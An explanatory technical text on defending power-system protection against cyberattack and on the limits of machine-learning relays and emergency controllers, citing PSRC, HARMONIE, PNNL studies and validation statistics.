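Network separation keeps protection traffic away from office systems, and ideally away from the EMS too. WECC considers it highly desirable for a RAS owner to own the scheme's communication channels, or to lease them from another utility that understands the requirements. It expects leased telephone circuits to be unreliable. Separate fibre and radio equipment costs money to install and maintain, and staff can no longer reach everything from one desk. A private network still needs controls wherever something else connects to it, as the second Polish heat and power plant showed.

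Read-only links let a relay send alarms and fault records to the control centre without accepting anything in return. The strictest version uses hardware that can transmit in only one direction, so no software error can reverse the flow of data. An engineer has to visit the substation for every setting change or firmware update. Such a link also rules out remote arming of a RAS and the hourly UFLS updates that Ali and Pandey propose. Operators still need to open and close breakers remotely, which requires a two-way path. The benefit of the read-only link depends on keeping that path away from the relay's settings.

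Local approval is a compromise in which engineers can prepare and send a new setting remotely, but the relay applies it only after someone at the substation turns a switch. This makes it much harder for an intruder to change hundreds of relays at once, but it also slows corrections. If a correction affects 200 substations and each visit takes half a day, one crew needs 100 working days, and the relays it hasn't reached keep the wrong setting. Some utilities arm their RAS with a local switch, which WECC accepts but describes as most common at sites staffed around the clock.

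An automatic version of this check is at an early stage. In *Adaptive, Cyber-Physical Special Protection Schemes to Defend the Electric Grid*, Hossain-McKenzie, Calzada and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories and Texas A&M University propose that relays reject setting or firmware changes during a suspected attack, restore a backup copy of their settings, or switch to backup protection. These responses would be faster than a crew's, but a false alarm could block a correction the relay needs, and restoring a backup copy helps only if the saved settings were correct.

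Hardware can limit the effect of any instruction. A controller at a 100 MW battery might restrict scheduled changes to 10 MW per second, so that going from full charging to full discharging takes 20 seconds instead of less than one. This would give governors and operators time to respond. The limit must not apply to the battery's automatic response to falling frequency, which has to be fast. It also has to allow normal operation, so it can reduce the damage from a bad instruction but not rule out damage entirely. Where several schemes share one logic processor, WECC suggests considering whether to split them among separate processors. Splitting them limits the effect of one failure but leaves more equipment to test.

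Dispatch can also hold back extra margin. *Protecting the Grid Against MAD Attacks* describes two algorithms that choose generator outputs so that a sudden change in demand does not immediately overload any line. On a 39-bus test grid, protecting against a 9% rise in demand increased operating costs by about 6%, according to Route Fifty (2019). For a large grid, that would be a high daily cost to guard against a rare attack. The dispatch software also sets the margin, so the margin offers no protection if that software fails. A separate program with its own copy of the limits would have to check the software's output.

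Diverse backup relays, from different manufacturers or using different principles, reduce the risk from a shared firmware fault. A line differential relay and a distance relay make a good pair because many of the conditions that cause one to operate incorrectly do not affect the other. The equipment is affordable. Schweitzer and colleagues estimated that going from one line scheme to three added about $29,000. The continuing cost is probably larger, since staff have to learn two sets of software, keep two kinds of spare parts and calculate two sets of settings, each of which adds a chance of error. If both calculations start from the same wrong line impedance, different hardware will not help. Measuring the line's impedance directly, and having a second engineer calculate the backup settings from that measurement, removes this error.

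## Machine learning inside relays and remedial action schemes

An ordinary relay classifies measurements as fault or no fault using a threshold that an engineer sets. For a learned relay, a training program finds the boundary between the two classes from thousands of labelled examples, often using combinations of measurements that have no simple physical meaning. A second engineer cannot check that boundary by recalculating it.

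Few devices in service use machine learning. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2023), a report by IEEE's relaying committee (PSRC), describes two applications in use and treats the rest as emerging. It calls widespread deployment "still at a very early stage". The working group now has approval to prepare an update.

### Two uses in the field and one long experiment

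The first application is to decide when to reclose a line. On some high-voltage lines, the breakers can open only the faulted phase and reclose it, typically within a second. While that phase is open, the two live phases can feed a small secondary arc through the capacitance between the conductors. If the breaker recloses before this arc goes out, the fault returns and the relay trips the line without reclosing it again.

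A commercial product detects the end of the arc by combining a neural network with two conventional methods, based on harmonics and voltage angle. The network examines the voltage waveform of the open phase, and PSRC's illustration of it has only nine neurons. Most of its training data came from simulations, but it also included many real recordings from customers. In one example, detecting the end of the arc could have cut the wait before reclosing from 1.2 to 0.5 seconds. An error may delay reclosing or make it fail, but it does not stop the relay from clearing the original fault.

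The second application calculates relay settings offline, before anyone changes a relay. During a blackout in part of Colombia, a distance relay on a 115 kV line failed to trip for a fault at the far substation. The owner found that the protection study had used the wrong line length, corrected it to 6 km and needed new settings. An optimisation program simulated many faults, scored candidate settings and combined the better ones over 22 rounds. The score rose from 27.8% with conventional settings to 50.2%. Engineers then noticed that zone 1 could still trip for some faults at the far substation, so they added a delay of 100 milliseconds.

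Detecting high-impedance faults has been a research problem for much longer. A broken conductor lying on ice or dry ground may draw too little current to trip an overcurrent relay, but it can still start a fire or electrocute someone. In 1991, a project at New York State Electric & Gas trained a neural network on more than 300 sets of field recordings and combinations of them. The network could detect a 13 kV conductor that had fallen onto ice if its input included the current's rate of change. More than thirty years later, PSRC still lists this use as emerging.

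### Near-perfect scores and false trips

In *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems*, Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026) tested three learned detectors on 9,022 simulated faults on a 90 kV double line. One used decision trees, one used a convolutional neural network, and one used logistic regression, a simple linear method. Each detector examined the latest 20 milliseconds of current and voltage and made a new decision every 2.5 milliseconds.

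All three detectors scored above 0.999 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two classes, where 1 is perfect. Oelhaf and colleagues then set each detector's threshold to allow false trips in about 0.1% of fault-free time windows. At those thresholds, the decision trees missed 0.007% of windows during a developed fault, while logistic regression missed 1.99%, about 280 times as many.

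The trees typically detected a fault within 1.3 milliseconds, not counting filtering, communication or the breaker. False trips were more of a problem. They came mostly just after a fault had cleared, when the waveforms were still settling, and many overlapping windows gave each detector many chances to be wrong. Stricter thresholds reduced them, but at a price:

| False trips allowed per window | Trees: fault windows missed | Trees: simulations with a false trip after clearing | Neural network: fault windows missed | Neural network: simulations with a false trip after clearing |
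|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.007% | 11.3% | 0.008% | 12.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.195% | 1.6% | 0.039% | 2.1% |
| 0.001% | 1.6% | 0.2% | 3.1% | 0.3% |

A false trip at that moment is especially harmful because the grid may have just lost a line. A relay could require several positive decisions in a row before tripping. Requiring four would add 7.5 milliseconds, which most lines could tolerate, but Oelhaf and colleagues did not test this.

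The detectors also had perfectly synchronised measurements from eight relay locations. A real relay with the same inputs would depend on communication links, which an overcurrent or basic distance relay does not need. The simulations left out transformer energisation and other switching events that can resemble faults, so they may understate the false-trip rates.

### Too few faults to count

Each simulation lasts one second, so the whole set covers about two and a half hours. Schweitzer and colleagues estimated that a single conventional permissive scheme goes 43 years between false trips. Nobody can demonstrate a comparable record with a few hours of data, even if those hours contain far more faults than usual.

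Missed faults are just as hard to count. If a detector handles *n* independent, representative faults without a miss, then with 95% confidence

miss rate < 3 / n, approximately

Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 faults without a miss. PSRC cites figures from the State Grid Corporation of China that amount to one fault a year for every 310 km of high-voltage line. A 100 km line would therefore take about 9,300 years to have 3,000 faults. The company's whole network has around 2,000 faults a year, so it would reach 3,000 in 18 months, but faults on other lines count only if they produce the same signals at the relay.

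Recordings often lack labels too. In a project that PSRC describes, researchers collected 1,013 disturbance files from four synchronised sensors at a utility in the south-western United States. They could explain only 84 of the files from the utility's log, including 58 faults. They grouped the rest by similarity, used their expertise to label the groups and generated 3,495 simulated events for training.

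Simulation can produce any number of faults, but it also reproduces any mistake in its model. Published accuracy figures can be hard to interpret even if the simulation is accurate. One study covered by *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (2025) reports 99.5% accuracy at detecting when a small grid has separated from the main one, using simulated data and an unspecified number of samples. *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2026) sets out what such studies should report, including timing and validation, and *EvEMTBench* (2026) offers an open benchmark. Both make studies easier to compare, but they can't supply the missing field recordings.

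An accuracy figure is also hard to interpret unless it specifies what is being counted. PSRC warns that a 99.9% success rate could still mean dozens of wrong operations or failures to operate every day across a major grid. An error rate of 0.1% across the 19,370 protection operations that NERC counted in 2024 would mean only 19 errors that year, far fewer than the 1,085 misoperations that occurred. But a detector that decides every 2.5 milliseconds makes about 35 million decisions a day, so an error rate of 0.1% per decision would produce about 35,000 errors a day and make the detector unusable.

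The grid also changes while engineers gather evidence. A new line, a retired power station or an update to inverter software can alter the waveforms that a fault produces. PSRC notes that retraining a relay after each change may take it out of service, which leaves the network less protected in the meantime.

### HARMONIE: sorting faults from attacks

Hossain-McKenzie and colleagues propose that relays reject setting changes during a suspected attack, which requires a way to recognise the attack. Their remedial action scheme, HARMONIE, takes voltage, current and frequency from sensors on the grid, and counts the data packets that computers on the control network send to one another. A neural network then estimates the probability of a physical disturbance and the probability of a cyber disturbance, which together classify the situation as normal, physical, cyber or both.

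In the first tests, Hossain-McKenzie and colleagues simulated 50 two-minute scenarios on a nine-bus grid, including line faults, false trip commands and floods of network traffic. They trained the classifier on 30 scenarios and kept ten for the final test. It scored 0.95 for cyber disturbances and 0.92 for physical ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. With about a tenth of the training data, the scores fell to 0.52 and 0.60.

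*Harmonized Automatic Relay Mitigation of Nefarious Intentional Events (HARMONIE)*, the final project report by Hossain-McKenzie, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), describes a larger neural network that made no errors on the validation samples. The report warns against reading too much into this result. The full dataset had only 600 samples, each 32 seconds long, covering line outages, floods of network traffic and the two combined. About 31 of the 120 validation samples would have contained a disturbance, so by the 3/n rule the true miss rate could be almost 10%. On deliberately distorted training samples, the neural network missed about a quarter of the disturbances.

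The classifier averages its data over one second, which is too slow for clearing a fault. It instead chooses a response, such as rerouting network traffic or changing how relays vote. Ordinary two-out-of-three voting compares only trip decisions, but HARMONIE's relays exchange measurements, agree on an estimate of the grid's state and then vote on what to do. The scheme can reduce a suspect relay's weight to zero.

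Suppose three relays report an area's load as 300, 302 and 450 MW, and the third is wrong. Their average is 351 MW. Excluding the third relay corrects the average to 301 MW, but if the classifier excludes the first relay by mistake, the average rises to 376 MW, which is worse than with no classifier. An attacker who can create suspicious traffic around a healthy relay might be able to cause that mistake.

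Newer work focuses on classification. *The Wisdom of the Crowd* (2025) combines several models to tell cyberattacks from faults, and *Transformer is All You Need* (2026) applies an attention-based network to grids with many inverters.

### Reinforcement learning for emergency control

Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, used reinforcement learning to decide which customers to disconnect when voltage in cities recovers slowly after a fault. Conventional under-voltage load shedding disconnects fixed blocks of load when local voltage stays low for a set time. The learned controller uses data from a wider area and can disconnect a different amount of load in each place, then act again as the grid responds.

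Huang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Intelligent Emergency Control for Large-scale Power Systems*, tested this on a synthetic Texas grid with more than 3,000 buses. They trained the controller in three stages:

1. They trained a separate controller for each of three large cities or load centres, sampling all the scenarios at random.
2. They continued training with extra examples of the scenarios that the controllers handled badly.
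3. They trained the three together, because a fault between two load centres can affect both.

Training used 14,000 scenarios, and testing used another 56,000. On average, the controller shed 26% less load than the conventional scheme, and it scored better in 99.7% of the test scenarios, or all but about 170. The operating conditions came from two summer months, so the test does not cover a mild spring day with low demand and high solar output.

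The design includes two safeguards. A filter based on voltage-recovery standards blocks actions that are unnecessary or likely to do harm. Conventional load shedding stays in place as a backup, with a longer delay, in case the learned controller does too little. The researchers included this backup in the training simulations so that the controller would learn to work alongside it.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested deep reinforcement learning for emergency control on a model of the western grid with about 20,000 buses, using data from the utility PacifiCorp. *High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control (HADREC)* (2023) reports roughly a 20% improvement in response time and a 70% improvement in the amount of generation tripped, compared with the existing industrial application. The project aimed to give operators recommended actions within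 seconds instead of minutes, not to disconnect customers automatically.

These results date from before 2025. *Learning and Fast Adaptation for Grid Emergency Control* addresses one weakness, poor performance when grid conditions change, by training a controller to adapt quickly. Ali and Pandey's 2025 proposal for hourly UFLS settings is more cautious because each relay still trips by itself.

Machine learning can also be limited to the arming of a remedial action scheme. Hossain-McKenzie and colleagues describe an earlier PNNL tool that used a year of utility data to update the arming coefficients of an existing scheme at the Jim Bridger power plant. The scheme's basic design stayed the same, so engineers could still check which outage would trigger it and what it would trip.

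### Limiting what a learned element can do

Control-room staff usually expect to be able to overrule an automated tool. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) lists manual control among six conditions for accepting one. Staff cannot overrule a line relay in time, because a person needs roughly a quarter of a second to react to a simple signal, and a high-speed relay and breaker have cleared the fault by then. Any human review has to happen before the relay is installed or after the event.

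The safest role for a learned element is to advise, for example by flagging a relay operation that looks wrong so that an engineer can investigate. If it has to act in real time, much depends on how it connects to the fixed relay. Suppose the fixed relay misses 1% of faults on its line and trips wrongly for 5% of nearby disturbances, while the learned element has rates of 0.2% and 2%. If their errors are independent:

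| Arrangement | Faults missed | False trips for nearby disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed relay alone | 1% | 5% |
| Learned element may only block a trip | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Either may trip | 0.002% | 6.9% |

A blocking element suits locations where false trips are the main problem. But if the learned element also misclassifies half of the disturbances that cause the fixed relay to trip falsely, the false-trip rate falls only to 2.5%.

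A time limit on the block reduces the harm from a mistake, but whether the limit is short enough depends on the dispatch. Suppose the block ends after three cycles, so a fault that would have cleared in six cycles clears in nine. In the earlier example of power stations exporting to a city, the generators stay in step at 1,000 MW, where the critical clearing time is 11.5 cycles. They fall out of step at 1,400 MW, where it is 6.5 cycles.

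#### Fixed backup and bounded actions

PNNL's slower conventional backup has a similar drawback. The area in the earlier example has 10,000 MW of load, 2,500 MW of missing generation and 40 GW·s of stored energy. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, UFLS stops the fall at 58.3 Hz. If engineers lengthen the delay to 0.5 seconds to let a learned controller act first, and that controller fails, frequency falls to just under 58.0 Hz, below the North American limit. The backup has to pass its own studies with the learned controller switched off.

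Bounds can also apply to the action itself. A scheme might let a learned program choose how much generation to arm, but only between a minimum set by fixed studies and a maximum set by how much generation the wider grid can lose. This prevents extreme choices, but wide bounds still allow serious errors, and narrow bounds remove much of the benefit.

#### Checks before and after installation

Another option is to use learning only to produce ordinary relay settings. *A Probabilistic Approach to Adaptive Protection in the Smart Grid* (2023) turns data into standard inverse-time curves, which engineers can plot and check like any others. The relay then runs the curve without a neural network. This gives up some flexibility, but it seems the easiest option to fit into existing reviews.

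A formal check can prove that a neural network's output is correct for every input in a stated range, for example that the network always trips when current is above one value and voltage is below another. Ordinary testing covers only selected points in that range. Formal proofs are easier for small networks, and they do not cover a real fault whose waveform lies outside the range.

Replaying recorded faults tests a relay against real waveforms. PSRC recommends evaluating with field data even when all the training data are simulated, and Oelhaf and colleagues point to separate work in 2026 on real recordings that include switching and transformer energisation. However, a recording cannot show how the grid would have behaved if the new relay had acted differently, and it may date from when the grid had fewer inverters.

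Engineers can also use a monitoring period, as PSRC suggests, in which the learned element receives live measurements but is not connected to the breaker. This should reveal false trips sooner than missed faults, because switching and distant disturbances are much more common than faults on the line itself. At the Chinese fault rate, a 100 km line would have its first fault after about three years on average.

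### The case for learning and the risk of shared errors

The best reason to accept some of this difficulty is that inverters can mislead conventional relays. A learned relay could combine many weak signs of a fault, including high-frequency signals that engineers cannot easily relate to the fault's location with circuit equations.

PSRC reasonably questions why a learned relay would do better than a conventional one if it uses the same measurements that already mislead the conventional one, and why anyone should trust it if it uses more abstract patterns. The test by Oelhaf and colleagues does not settle this. Their trees and neural network missed no more than 0.02% of windows for any type of fault, but they compared them with a deliberately simple current detector instead of a complete modern relay, and did not break down the results by inverter share. There is little reason to replace line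 differential protection where it already works. High-impedance faults and backup protection near inverters look like better places to start.

PSRC argues that conventional relays tend to fail in predictable ways that engineers can understand and correct, while learned relays do badly on signals unlike their training data. Suppose a learned relay misses 0.1% of faults in familiar conditions and 10% in unfamiliar ones, which occur in 1% of hours. Its average miss rate is only 0.2%, so an engineer who looked only at the average would not see how much worse the relay does in unfamiliar conditions.

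A learned dispatch program trained on the same simulated grid could be wrong in those same hours. If the simulation misrepresents how inverters behave at low voltage, the dispatch program may load a corridor too heavily, and the relay may then fail to recognise a fault on it. A second copy of the relay would not help, because it would have the same error. A different kind of backup, set from a separate grid model, would reduce the risk, as long as the dispatch leaves it enough time and fault current to work.
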